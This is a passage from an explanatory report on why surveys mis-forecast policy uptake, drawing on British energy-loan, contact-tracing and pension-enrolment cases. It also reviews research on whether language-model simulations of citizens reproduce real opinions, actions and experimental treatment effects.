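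Fifty-six percent of smartphone owners downloaded the app, but the 56% uptake required in the Oxford model was a share of the whole population, including children and people without smartphones. The app records a meeting only if both people are using it, so if users and non-users mixed at random, 56% uptake would cover about 31% of meetings and 28% uptake about 8%. Deaths in the simulation fell roughly in proportion to the number of users, so the loss of benefit was smaller than the fall in the share of meetings covered.

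The early survey also predicted differences between countries poorly. In the survey, people in France and Italy were more supportive than people in Germany. Yet 32% to 45% of the population downloaded the app in countries such as Germany, Switzerland and Finland, compared with 15% to 19% in France, Italy and Spain, according to *Factors Associated With Using the COVID-19 Mobile Contact-Tracing App*. The paper's explanations include differences in promotion and extra functions in the German and British apps, such as a link for booking a test. Respondents could not have known about these in March, before the apps existed.

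Later or differently worded questions came closer to actual downloads. *Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Blom, Wenz and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 3,276 adults in Germany during the week of the app's launch. It estimated that 81% of people aged 18 to 77 were able to install the app and that 35% were also willing to, which is within the range of later downloads. In a French survey of 1,003 people, *Early Acceptability of a Mobile App for Contact Tracing*, 19% supported a tracing app and 50% were reluctant. The 19% may be close to actual downloads partly by luck, because it counts only the firmest supporters. The German figure is the more credible forecast, since it came from people who could already download the app and left out those without the means to run it.

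The app did not replace lockdowns, and England had further national ones in November 2020 and January 2021. But *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* cites an estimate that the app prevented about one million cases and 10,000 deaths in England and Wales in its first year. Hinch and colleagues had found that the app would reduce infections at any level of use, so officials had reason to launch it even if they doubted that 56% of the population would take part. Because the model covered the full range of uptake, the decision depended less on the survey, whereas the Green Deal's business case needed uptake close to its forecast.

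### Pensions people could leave

Automatic enrolment, which began in October 2012, requires British employers to place eligible staff without a workplace pension into one, though staff may opt out. The Department for Work and Pensions at first assumed that 28% would opt out over the life of the program, and in 2014 it cut the figure to 15%. The department's *Automatic enrolment evaluation 2015* (2015) reports that about 10% had opted out by the end of August 2015. The rate in the 2017 survey of employers was 9%. According to CIPP's *NAO automatic enrolment progress report* (2015), a summary by the payroll profession's institute, the rate never went above 14% in the first three years.

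Employers had automatically enrolled about 5.47 million workers in workplace pensions by the end of September 2015. At an opt-out rate of 28%, more than 1.5 million of them would have left, compared with about 550,000 at 10%. The UK government's *Automatic enrolment review 2017* (2017) shows that participation among eligible employees rose from 55% in 2012 to 78% in 2016, with the largest increases among younger and lower-paid workers and in smaller firms.

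Inaction explains much of the difference, because workers who forgot the form, put it off or never opened the letter stayed in the pension. In the uptake formula, S is now the share of workers who say they would stay, c the share of that group who do stay, and d the share who stay after saying they would leave. Suppose 28% had said they would leave. If everybody else stayed, a final opt-out rate of 10% would mean that d was 64%. Forgetting and delay raised d here, whereas with the Green Deal they reduced c, because a household had to act to get a loan.

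Inertia is probably not the whole explanation. A worker who opts out gives up the employer's contribution, and the minimum contributions were small until 2018, so many people who thought about it had good reason to stay. The opt-out rate counts only people who leave in the first month. A pensions analyst quoted in HR Magazine's *DWP halves prediction of auto-enrolment opt-out rates* warned that the official rate was incomplete. A planner who wants to know people's retirement income also needs the number who stop paying years later.

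More workers stayed enrolled than forecast. The government welcomed this, but it raised employers' costs. An employer who enrolled 100 workers and budgeted for 72 to stay would have had to contribute for 90, a quarter more than planned. The program came in on time and under budget, according to Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a British think tank. The government enrolled the largest employers first and the smallest last, so it could correct the forecast using real opt-outs while most employers were still waiting to join. It kept the new opt-out assumption at 15%, above the 10% it was seeing, in case workers in small firms opted out more often. Those workers did, but not by enough to raise the average.

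### Can planners predict the direction of the error?

| | Green Deal | Contact-tracing app | Pension enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to people who do nothing | No loan | No app | They join |
| Effort needed to take part | Assessment, quotes and a credit agreement | A download, on a suitable phone | None |
| Cost to the person | Interest of 7–10% | Free | A small share of pay |
| Expected | £1.1 billion of loans | 75% said they would install it (five countries) | 72% stay |
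| Recorded | £50 million | 41% using it (Britain, November 2020) | 90% stay |

In these three cases, forecasts overstated uptake when people had to act to take part, and the error grew with the effort and cost. Forecasts understated uptake when people were included unless they opted out. Three policies can't establish a general rule, since they differ in many other ways, and the pension figure was an official assumption rather than a count of workers' own answers.

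Comparisons within the cases provide a little more evidence. While the Green Deal struggled, a companion scheme that obliged energy suppliers to improve homes, usually for free or at a subsidized price, reached more than 1.3 million homes by the end of 2015. Households were clearly willing to have insulation or a new boiler when somebody else arranged and paid for it. Suppliers faced penalties for missing their targets, so they looked for households much harder than the Green Deal's providers did. Uptake of the Green Deal rose when the department simplified the loan process, but far too little to rescue the scheme.

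Altmann and colleagues also asked people about an app that phone companies would install automatically. 68% said they would keep it, while 75% said they would install a voluntary one. A simulation that took these answers literally would recommend the voluntary app. Altmann and colleagues expected the automatic version to end up on more phones, because procrastination and ignorance would no longer stop people from getting the app. They found that people with little trust in the government disliked the automatic version most, so a government could still lose users by imposing it. The answers are useful for learning how people feel about being given no choice, but they are a bad guide to how many will bother to uninstall an app.

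The rule leaves out the number of people who say yes. Rearranging the uptake formula gives the error in a forecast that takes everyone at their word:

U − S = (1 − S)·d − S·(1 − c)

The first term is the people who said no but took part anyway, and the second is the people who said yes but did not. The two are equal when S = d ÷ (1 − c + d). The survey overstates uptake when the share of people who say yes is above this value, and understates it when the share is below. With c = 50% and d = 10%, as in the flood district, the value is about 17%. Since 60% of the owners say they would sell, a forecast that assumed they would all do as they said would be too high.

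Defaults, effort and cost matter because they change c and d. If a loan is so much trouble to get that only 10% of the willing take it and 1% of the unwilling change their minds, the balance falls to about 1%, and almost any survey will overstate demand. If joining is automatic, c might be 98% and d 64%. The balance rises to about 97%, so the survey understates participation unless nearly everybody says they will stay. Between these extremes, whether the survey overstates or understates participation depends on S. Going home took the immigrants in the Dutch survey great effort, so the simple rule would have predicted that fewer would return than had expected to. More did, because so few had expected to return that those who left unexpectedly, though a small share of the rest, outnumbered those who had expected to leave but stayed.

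The return of Syrian refugees in 2025 is a more recent case. Staying was the default and leaving was costly, and about 27% of those surveyed that January intended to go back within a year. The balance is at or below about 12% at any of the conversion rates from the four emigration studies, so the formula predicts that fewer than 27% returned. The prediction could be wrong, because conditions in Syria were changing fast and people who had planned to stay could change their minds. If half of those who intended to return did so, the total would pass 27% only if more than 18% of the others also returned. The UN's count of returns cannot be used to test the prediction, because it covers more countries than the survey did. A test would require a second interview with the same families, or a count of departures from the surveyed countries over the full year.

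## Do language-model citizens act like people or only answer like them?

The uptake forecasts so far have depended on conversion rates that surveys don't supply. Simulating homeowners with a language model may not solve this problem. The modeler can tell a simulated homeowner to decide instead of asking what it would decide, but both replies are text from the same model. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) notes that developers train language models to generate text, not to imitate how people make decisions. The modeler usually adds a persona based on survey answers or an interview, then checks the result against more survey answers, so a simulation could pass every check even if its citizens, unlike real people, always did what they said.

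The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 study that had both opinions and a recorded action for the same people. The simulated participants' actions followed their opinions much more closely than the real participants' actions did.

### How researchers came to trust simulated answers

Argyle and colleagues started this line of work with a 2023 study in which answers from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, reproduced patterns across demographic groups. They called the simulated respondents "silicon samples".

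In 2024 Park and colleagues simulated specific individuals instead of groups. They interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. The agents reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The score is a ratio because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. If participants repeated 80% of their answers and the agents matched 68%, for example, the score would be 68 ÷ 80 = 85%. Simile, the company working with Gallup, grew out of this research.

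The 85% figure compares simulated answers with people's answers, so it doesn't measure whether the simulations act like people. The data behind it are not public, so outsiders can't tell how closely the interviews had already covered the survey's topics. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* before running their own tests on a public dataset.

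### When opinions and actions are both on record

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) uses an international experiment on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The organizers randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of 11 short interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies.

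They could also have trees planted by checking pages of numbers, a deliberately dull task. Each finished page added one tree, up to eight. The number of trees therefore measures effort, although the task took people only a few minutes and they did it in the same session as the survey.

Li and Ji wrote a persona for every participant, covering age, gender, country, education, household appliances, social status and politics, and added the text of any intervention that person had received. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) predicted the person's belief, policy support and number of trees in separate runs. The researchers tried a plain prompt, a prompt that included the responses of six similar people, and a prompt that told the model to reason from the person's values to their beliefs, then to their sense of obligation, and finally to the outcome. These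 are the correlations between belief and trees planted for GPT-4o-mini:

| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Real participants | 0.11 |
| Simulated, plain prompt | 0.39 |
| Simulated, with six similar people's responses | 0.49 |
| Simulated, with reasoning from values | 0.75 |

Belief accounted for about 1% of the variation in tree planting among real people, but 56% among people simulated with the third prompt. That prompt follows a psychological theory in which values lead to action, so the model applied the theory to everyone it simulated.

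Part of the difference could be noise. Real people answer carelessly or get interrupted, which weakens correlations, while the researchers set the models to give nearly the same reply every time. In another dataset, discussed below, about 61% of the variation in people's answers to the same question was stable from one survey to the next. If both measures were only that reliable, a true correlation of 0.39 would show up as about 0.24. That is still twice the human correlation, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

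Believing in climate change is also different from intending to plant trees. In the psychological research that Sheeran and Webb reviewed, intentions and behavior correlate at about 0.53 on average. With the third prompt, a general belief correlated more strongly with a specific act in the simulation than real people's intentions usually do with their behavior. Nobody has used these data to show that the models would also exaggerate the link between an intention and the act it concerns.

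An exaggerated link can leave a forecast of the total untouched and still distort the effect of a campaign. Suppose 60% of the owners in the flood district think buyouts are a good idea and 34% sell. The formula used for stated intentions also works for opinions, with c as the share of supporters who sell and d as the share of the others who do. The correlation between opinion and sale then fixes both:

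c − d = r × √(U(1 − U)) ÷ √(S(1 − S))

Here r is the correlation, S is 60% and U is 34%. If c and d stay fixed, a campaign that wins over another 20% of owners adds 20 × (c − d) percentage points of sales.

| Correlation | Supporters who sell (c) | Others who sell (d) | Extra homes sold after the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 38% | 28% | 43 |
| 0.39 | 49% | 11% | 151 |
| 0.49 | 53% | 6% | 190 |

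All three rows give 680 sales without the campaign, so a modeler who checked only the total would not notice the difference. The correlations come from tree planting and could be quite different for house sales.

Telling the model that people often don't act on their opinions did not reliably make its estimates more accurate. Li and Ji tried two versions of this instruction with GPT-4o-mini on three interventions: the message about scientific consensus, a message that more and more people are taking action, and a letter written as one's future self. The first version told the model to infer attitudes and behavior independently, which increased the error in the estimated effect on tree planting by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points for all three interventions. The second stated that behavior usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes. It reduced the error by about 2 points for the consensus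 message, made almost no difference for the message about other people, and increased the error by 8 points for the letter.

The general statement is true, but it doesn't specify how much each intervention changes behavior. The model had already underestimated the effect of the letter, so instructing it to expect less made the estimate worse. A modeler who gave every simulated owner a 50% chance of following through would likewise underestimate the effect of a caseworker's visit that raised the real rate to 80%.

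The researchers also rewrote the three interventions to argue against climate action. Simulated beliefs and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, while simulated tree planting changed inconsistently. GPT-4o-mini's responses evidently reflected the texts' arguments, but not how the texts would affect what people did.

Similar wording may explain part of the tight link. Someone who agrees that automated cars are safe will probably also agree that they would feel comfortable in one, and a program can guess this from the two sentences alone. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested how well such guessing works. They hid some of each respondent's answers to two surveys about vehicles and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small to fill them in. A simple program also filled them in, by choosing the reply closest in meaning to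 one the person had already given.

The language models usually did better than the program, so they use more than wording. But they did no better than the program on a survey of light electric vehicles that nobody had published online, when only 20% of the answers were known. The models may have seen the other survey, on automated vehicles, during training, because its data are public. A new policy is more like the unpublished survey. A model that relies only on wording will predict that a simulated person who is worried about floods is likely to accept a buyout, whatever the state of their mortgage.

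### Are the answers themselves right?

A planner could avoid this problem by asking simulated people only for their opinions and intentions, then using records of real behavior to estimate how often people act on them. This works only if the simulated answers are accurate, and their accuracy depends on what the planner wants to know.

Average answers are the easiest thing for simulated citizens to reproduce. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between average simulated and human answers across 133 questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with the General Social Survey and with World Values Survey data from 63 countries. The models' estimates of the percentage of a group that would choose each option were usually close to the real distribution, particularly for American attitudes.

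Individuals are much harder to simulate. Peng and colleagues built "digital twins" of 1,784 Americans by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. In 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing news, they asked the people and their twins the same questions. They scored accuracy as one minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows how well the twins predict who will answer higher or lower than others.

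| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The 500 answers made the model better at ranking people but barely brought its predictions closer to what each person said. Ahn and colleagues explain why accuracy scores can look good anyway. Suppose owners rate a buyout from 0 to 100, the average is 60, and one owner says 80. Her answer is the average plus a personal deviation of 20. A forecaster who predicts 60 for everyone will be fairly close for most people without knowing anything about any of them.

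Ahn and colleagues compared this average with language-model predictions in four datasets, and the average did better in all four. In one dataset, people's repeated answers matched their own earlier ones with a score of 81.6 out of 100. The average scored 75.6, or 93% of that figure, and the language model scored 72.7, or 89%. A model can therefore reach a ratio in the high eighties and still predict less accurately than the average. Ahn and colleagues did not have Park's interview data, so the 85% for those agents has not been compared with an average in this way. One of the four datasets held Argyle's original GPT-3 predictions, which also scored slightly below the average.

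Only a small part of a person's deviation is a general tendency to give high or low answers. Most of the stable part is specific to particular questions. For example, one owner likes her neighbors but distrusts the regional government, while another feels the reverse. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. A planner would probably learn more about an owner from a short question about the buyout than from a two-hour interview about the owner's life. However, the twins did much better on ten questions about support for policies than on other topics, which is more encouraging for governments.

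The average can serve as a baseline only if somebody has asked real people the question. A planner with a new policy may have no such survey, and a simulated average could then be better than nothing. Peng and colleagues found that their twins estimated the average answer to a question about as accurately as a random sample of ten people. A planner who can telephone 30 owners will usually learn more that way.

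### Too little variation, in the wrong places

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured. Ahn and colleagues found that the spread of simulated answers to a typical question was 63% of the human spread in the same data, and about half in a collection of social science experiments. Argyle's GPT-3 predictions were an exception, varying almost as much as people's answers.

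Narrow variation in a simulation distorts forecasts of uptake because owners differ in the lowest price they would accept. Suppose that price is normally distributed, with an average of €300,000 and a standard deviation of €60,000. An offer of €330,000 would attract 69% of owners, but a simulation with the correct average and only 63% of the spread would forecast 79%. At €240,000, the real figure would be 16% and the simulated one 6%. The simulation makes owners too responsive to price, so a government using it would expect too much from a small increase in its offer.

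Simulations exaggerate differences between groups. Chen and colleagues found that political views account for about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers. Nearly all simulated people with the same politics gave the same answer. The Pew Research Center found a similar exaggeration in its tests.

The errors for each group can cancel in the total. If a district is split equally between retired couples and families, and 55% of the couples and 45% of the families would sell, half the district would sell. A simulation that gives 90% and 10% also forecasts half, but a government relying on it would expect empty streets around the retirement flats and full classrooms at the school. Chen and colleagues found that the models exaggerated gaps between groups two- to fourfold and picked the wrong group as the most extreme in at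 least half the cases.

On American attitudes, the best language model got 59% of individual answers right, no better than a simple table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On world values, with one answer per person, the table was right 39% of the time and the models between 17% and 25%. The larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smaller ones.

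Simulated people are also too well informed. The twins answered factual questions almost perfectly and more often chose the option a careful reasoner would choose. They were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for healthcare, and they reported using Netflix and TikTok less. Peng and colleagues found that the twins strongly tended to stay with the default in a well-known experiment, which the model had probably read about, but not in a new experiment that tested the same idea. A new government enrolment scheme would also be unfamiliar to the model, so a simulation could miss the effect of the default. In the British pension program, the default largely determined the result.

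### Adding more simulated people

A simulation of 2,000 owners costs little more than one of 200, but it may be no more accurate. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on party preference, attitudes to immigration, religion and reactions on Chinese social media to a company's stock collapse. As the number of simulated people grew, the gap between the simulated and real distributions shrank until there were about 50 to 100, then stayed roughly constant. With random samples of real answers, the gap kept shrinking toward zero.

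The arithmetic for a single percentage shows why:

typical error = √(b² + p(1 − p)/N)

Here p is the share who choose an option, N is the number of simulated people, and b is the error the model makes about everyone. Suppose b is 10 percentage points and p is 50%. With 100 simulated people, the typical error is 11.2 points. With 1,000 it is 10.1, and with 500 million it is still 10. A random sample of 25 real people also has a typical error of 10 points. The usual margin of error covers only the second term, so it would make the largest simulation look almost exact.

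Adding more detail about each person reduced the fixed error, but not reliably. In about a quarter of the steps where Wang and colleagues added information to the personas, accuracy for individuals and accuracy for the population moved in opposite directions. For example, on whether immigration is good for a country, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family got more individual answers right by choosing "quite good" more often. Many people did give that answer, but the model was already choosing it too often, and the gap between its share and the real share grew from 4 to 13 points. A modeler who selects personas by how many people they get right could therefore make the population forecast worse.

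### Models that learn from recorded choices

If text and interviews don't teach a model how people act, researchers can train it on what people did. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They trained Meta's Llama model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants in those experiments better than the specialized models psychologists had built for the same experiments.

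Centaur was trained on real choices, but most came from short laboratory games with small stakes or none. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1. They suggest that Centaur's older Llama base model or the format of their questions might be responsible.

Training on human responses helps most with situations like those in the training data. Ahn and colleagues examined Socrates, a model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science experiments and tested on 40 more. For the experiments it had seen, Socrates explained up to 7.6% of the variation in individuals' answers around the average, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4o-mini, which lacked that training. For the unseen experiments, which are the relevant comparison for a new buyout offer, the best version of Socrates explained 1.8%, the same as GPT-4o-mini.

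*S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Hong Kong, is another attempt, with 500 million synthetic personas of Chinese households. The researchers trained a small model, YN-mini, on 2.9 million examples of household finance. These examples are questionnaire answers and categories from household surveys, such as occupation or level of debt, not bank or payment records. So although the model picks options instead of writing text, it has mostly learned how people describe their finances.

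YN-mini chose the recorded option 74.6% of the time on questions the researchers had held back. Always giving the most common answer was right 71.8% of the time, so the information about each household added less than three percentage points.

The researchers then had the model decide for 12 million simulated households whether to borrow for a large purchase. All 2.4 million households headed by someone aged 65 or over postponed the purchase, whether the loan was 20,000 or 30,000 yuan. Li and colleagues say that anyone using the age pattern to forecast demand should first test it against what real older households buy. In a smaller trial, raising the purchase goal and the credit limit together by half increased spending by 17,148 yuan per household when the input was in English, but by only 1,194 yuan when it was in Chinese.

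They also compared forecasts with the recorded spending of 1,060 urban households in 2018, the year of a tax cut. Their best model, a larger one trained by a different method on 200,000 examples, forecast average spending 19.7% below the recorded level. Its error for individual households was only 2% smaller than the error from repeating each household's earlier spending. The model also predicted that households would spend less because of the tax cut, even though they had more money, so its slight gain in accuracy did not make its response to policy believable.

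*CityBehavEx* (2026), which combines a language model with other methods to simulate a city's residents, reproduced recorded patterns of movement more closely than earlier language-model simulators. The paper also tests how the simulated residents adapt to special events and choose transport. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) proposes a benchmark based on long records of what people did, which is closer to what planners need than a test on survey answers.

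Conversation is a harder test. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 49% of messages from customers simulated with GPT-4o were polite, compared with 15% from real customers. The simulated customers also gave more specific information and made fewer accusations, which made the task easier for the customer-service software they were testing. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that models and people make systematically different choices about risk.

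A model can also fail to act on what it knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap": a model can describe the turn-taking that would solve a coordination game and then fail to adapt to it in play. This differs from the human intention–behavior gap. People who intend to sell can fail to do so because a bank refuses a loan or a deadline passes. A model's failures in a game don't have these causes, so there is no reason to expect them to occur in the same households.

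### Have newer models solved this?

| Study | Models it tested | What they had to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Ji | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Claude 3 Haiku | Opinions and trees planted |
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, Centaur | Responses in 19 studies |
| Ahn and colleagues | Mostly existing predictions by GPT-3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others | Survey and experiment responses |
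| Chen and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, two Llama models | Survey answers |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two DeepSeek and seven Qwen3 models | Survey answers and social media reactions |
| Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl | Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Mistral 4 Small | Survey answers |
| Li and colleagues (Hong Kong) | GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra, their own models and others | Survey answers; for three of their own models, household spending |

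Only the Hong Kong study tested models from late 2026. In October, GPT-6 Luna chose the recorded answer 62.1% of the time, almost 10 points below a baseline that always predicted the most common answer. GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, scored 69.3% on a smaller sample, but the paper doesn't report the baseline for that sample. YN-mini scored about the same on the small sample as on the full test, so the baseline was probably near 72% on both. Astra therefore probably fell short of it too.

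Both comparisons are somewhat unfair to the GPT-6 models. The models had no access to the training answers from which the baseline takes the most common reply, and the researchers ran them at a low reasoning setting. Luna beat the baseline 35.7 to 32.2 on a score that gives rarer answers more weight.

More capable models have not done much better in the other tests either. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no better than GPT-4.1 as digital twins, and the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering had no consistent advantage over those that don't. These results are about answers, though, and the evidence that simulated actions follow opinions too closely comes from three small models. A stronger model might be better at judging which opinions people act on, but nobody has yet repeated the tree-planting comparison with a GPT-6 model.

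## Can a simulation predict the effect of a policy that has not been tried?

A government planning a policy may need two kinds of forecast. One is a level, such as the share of owners in the flood district who will sell. British officials misjudged levels in the Green Deal and in pension enrolment. The other is a treatment effect, the difference an intervention makes, such as how many more owners will sell if a caseworker helps them with the forms. Suppose 34% would sell without caseworkers and 40% with them. A simulation that predicts 34% in both cases gets the level nearly right, but it would lead the government to cancel the caseworkers. A simulation that predicts 60% and 66% gets the level badly wrong but correctly forecasts that caseworkers add 120 sales.

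A modeler can estimate a policy's effect by simulating one group with the policy and one without it, then subtracting one result from the other. If the simulated people are too agreeable, but this raises both results equally, the error cancels and the simulation could still show which policies work. But the error may be larger in one group than in the other, and Li and Ji found in their climate experiment that realistic answers don't show whether it is.

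### When a new policy changes the old patterns

A forecast based on plentiful, accurate records can still be wrong. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticized the large statistical models that governments then used to compare economic policies. The models relied on relations estimated from past data, such as how much firms invest at a given tax rate. Lucas argued that these relations come from people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. If the policy changes, expectations change too, and the old relation may no longer hold. One of his examples was a tax credit for investment. Firms will make purchases sooner if they expect the credit to end next year than if they expect it to last. A model estimated when firms expected the credit to last will therefore underestimate their response to a temporary one.

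Suppose that in every earlier buyout the government made only one offer, and 34% of owners sold. The regional government now plans to repeat its offer every year. Fewer owners may sell at first, because those who refuse this year can accept next year. The records cannot show how many will wait, because none of the earlier owners had that choice. A language model may predict that some owners will wait, but its training text describes how people behaved under policies that existed, so it also lacks data on how many.

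Economists who accepted Lucas's argument tried to model people's underlying motives, which might stay the same when the policy changes. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tested this approach in 2006 on Progresa, a Mexican program that paid poor families to keep their children in school. They used only data from before the payments began to estimate how parents weigh a child's schooling against the wages the child could earn. They could predict the effect of the payments because child wages differed between villages, and a payment for attending school lowers the cost of schooling much as a lower child wage does. The model's predictions tracked the effects measured in a randomized trial of the program.

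A simulation predicts the effect of an untried policy best when people have already faced something equivalent. House sales can show how owners weigh money against staying, but not how they react when half the street is leaving at once. The modeler may also give the simulated people the wrong motives, and the model can still fit past behavior well.

Another approach is to let simulated actors adapt to the rules. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulates China's national program for buying medicines in bulk. The government, the hospitals and the drug companies each learn by trial and error which strategy serves them best. The paper compares the simulated winners with the actual winners for 325 drugs in seven past rounds. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed winners and false ones, the simulation got 0.790. A version in which only the companies adapted got 0.784,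 so letting the other actors adapt added little accuracy. The comparison covers only bidding rounds that took place, so it does not test a forecast for a rule that nobody has tried.

### When people hear the forecast

People may also react to the forecast itself. If the regional government announces that 60% of owners will sell, some who wanted to stay may sell too because they expect the school to close. Others may hold out for a better price. In 2020, epidemic forecasts helped persuade the British government to impose a lockdown, so the unrestrained epidemic they described never happened, and nobody can check the forecasts against it.

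In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can still be correct if the forecaster allows for the reaction. Suppose that actual uptake U depends on the announced forecast F:

U = 20% + 0.4 × F

If the government announces that 60% of owners will sell, 44% sell. If it announces 33.3%, then 33.3% sell, and this is the only announcement that comes true. To find it, the forecaster has to know how strongly owners react to announcements, and a government making its first offer has no data on that.

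### How well models predict experiments

Randomized experiments can directly test forecast effects because their groups differ only by chance and by the treatment. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated people's responses to each version of the material, and the difference between versions was the predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasts did. The correlation was similarly high for studies that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, so memory does not explain the result.

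The outcomes in these experiments were survey answers, usually about attitudes and usually given soon after participants read a text. The later version of the paper, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), adds that the predictions systematically overstated effect sizes. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, writes in a commentary on the paper that the predicted effects were about twice the actual size. Correlations were lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, though pooled expert forecasts did about as well. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), correlations were also low for field experiments and for differences in effect between groups, such as men and women.

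Doubling all the predicted effects doesn't change their correlation with the actual effects. If two letters to owners would raise sales by 6 and 4 points, a simulation that predicts 12 and 8 still ranks them correctly. But if a letter is worth sending only when it adds at least 8 points, the predictions make both letters look worthwhile when neither is. A modeler could halve every predicted effect, but a correction that works for survey answers may be wrong for house sales.

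Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could predict the results of experiments in real settings, on topics such as job discrimination, household finance and enrolment in healthcare. They extracted 1,261 conclusions from 276 experiments published in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, the model read a description of the experiment and chose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The outcomes were much closer to what a planner cares about than survey answers are, but the model predicted only their direction. The researchers removed any numbers from the conclusions, so "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income".

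The results were public before the test, so GPT-4o might have remembered some of them. Chen, Hu and Lu point out that it was most accurate on papers published in 2024, after its training data ended in October 2023. This makes memorization less likely but doesn't rule it out, because economists often circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it.

The errors were concentrated in particular conclusions. When the researchers asked each question 20 times, the model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so a planner cannot detect an error by asking the model again and looking for disagreement. Chen, Hu and Lu link the failures to topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, especially in combination with how positive or negative the conclusion was. But these features explained only about 2% of the variation in accuracy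 in GPT-4o's best setup, so a planner could not learn much from them about which forecasts to distrust.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, used GPT-4o to simulate participants making individual and group decisions in three foreign-policy tasks from a 2022 study by Kertzer and colleagues. One task described the options in an epidemic as lives saved or lives lost. Another varied the deaths in a military incident and asked whether the adversary had acted on purpose, and a third varied who had proposed a deal. People decided alone, as a group of equals, or as advisers to a leader. When people decided alone, the simulation matched the direction and statistical significance of the human results in all three tasks. It matched the direction in five of the six group comparisons.

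This is modest evidence for a planner. Random guessing would get at least five of six directions right about 11% of the time. The results may have been in GPT-4o's training data, because the original study appeared before that data ended and the epidemic task is a version of one of the best-known experiments in psychology. The choices were also hypothetical. Zhu and colleagues recommend such simulations for picking which treatments to test on people, and there a wrong guess leads only to one unnecessary or missed experiment.

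Newer models are harder to check because, as Hewitt explains in Miller's *Social Science Moves In Silico* (2025), their training data include more of the published studies and some of them search the web. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, avoided the problem by using only economic studies whose results came out after each model's training data ended. The models could not search the web, and Vivalt asked them to report any results they recalled. They reported recalling none from the studies in the test, but did recall some from studies Vivalt had excluded because of earlier publicity.

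Vivalt had models forecast the size of each effect directly from the plan that researchers had registered before their study, without simulating people. Because outcomes have different units, Vivalt expressed all effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies between people. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Half were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect, and the average error was 0.098 SD. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for a baseline that always predicted no effect.

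For the buyout, where 34% of owners sell, one standard deviation (SD) is √(0.34 × 0.66), or about 47 percentage points. An error of 0.053 SD is about 2.5 points, or 50 homes, and an error of 0.098 SD is about 4.6 points, or 93 homes. Predictions with errors of this size are accurate enough to distinguish a measure that adds 15 points from one that has no effect, but not to choose between measures that add 4 and 6 points.

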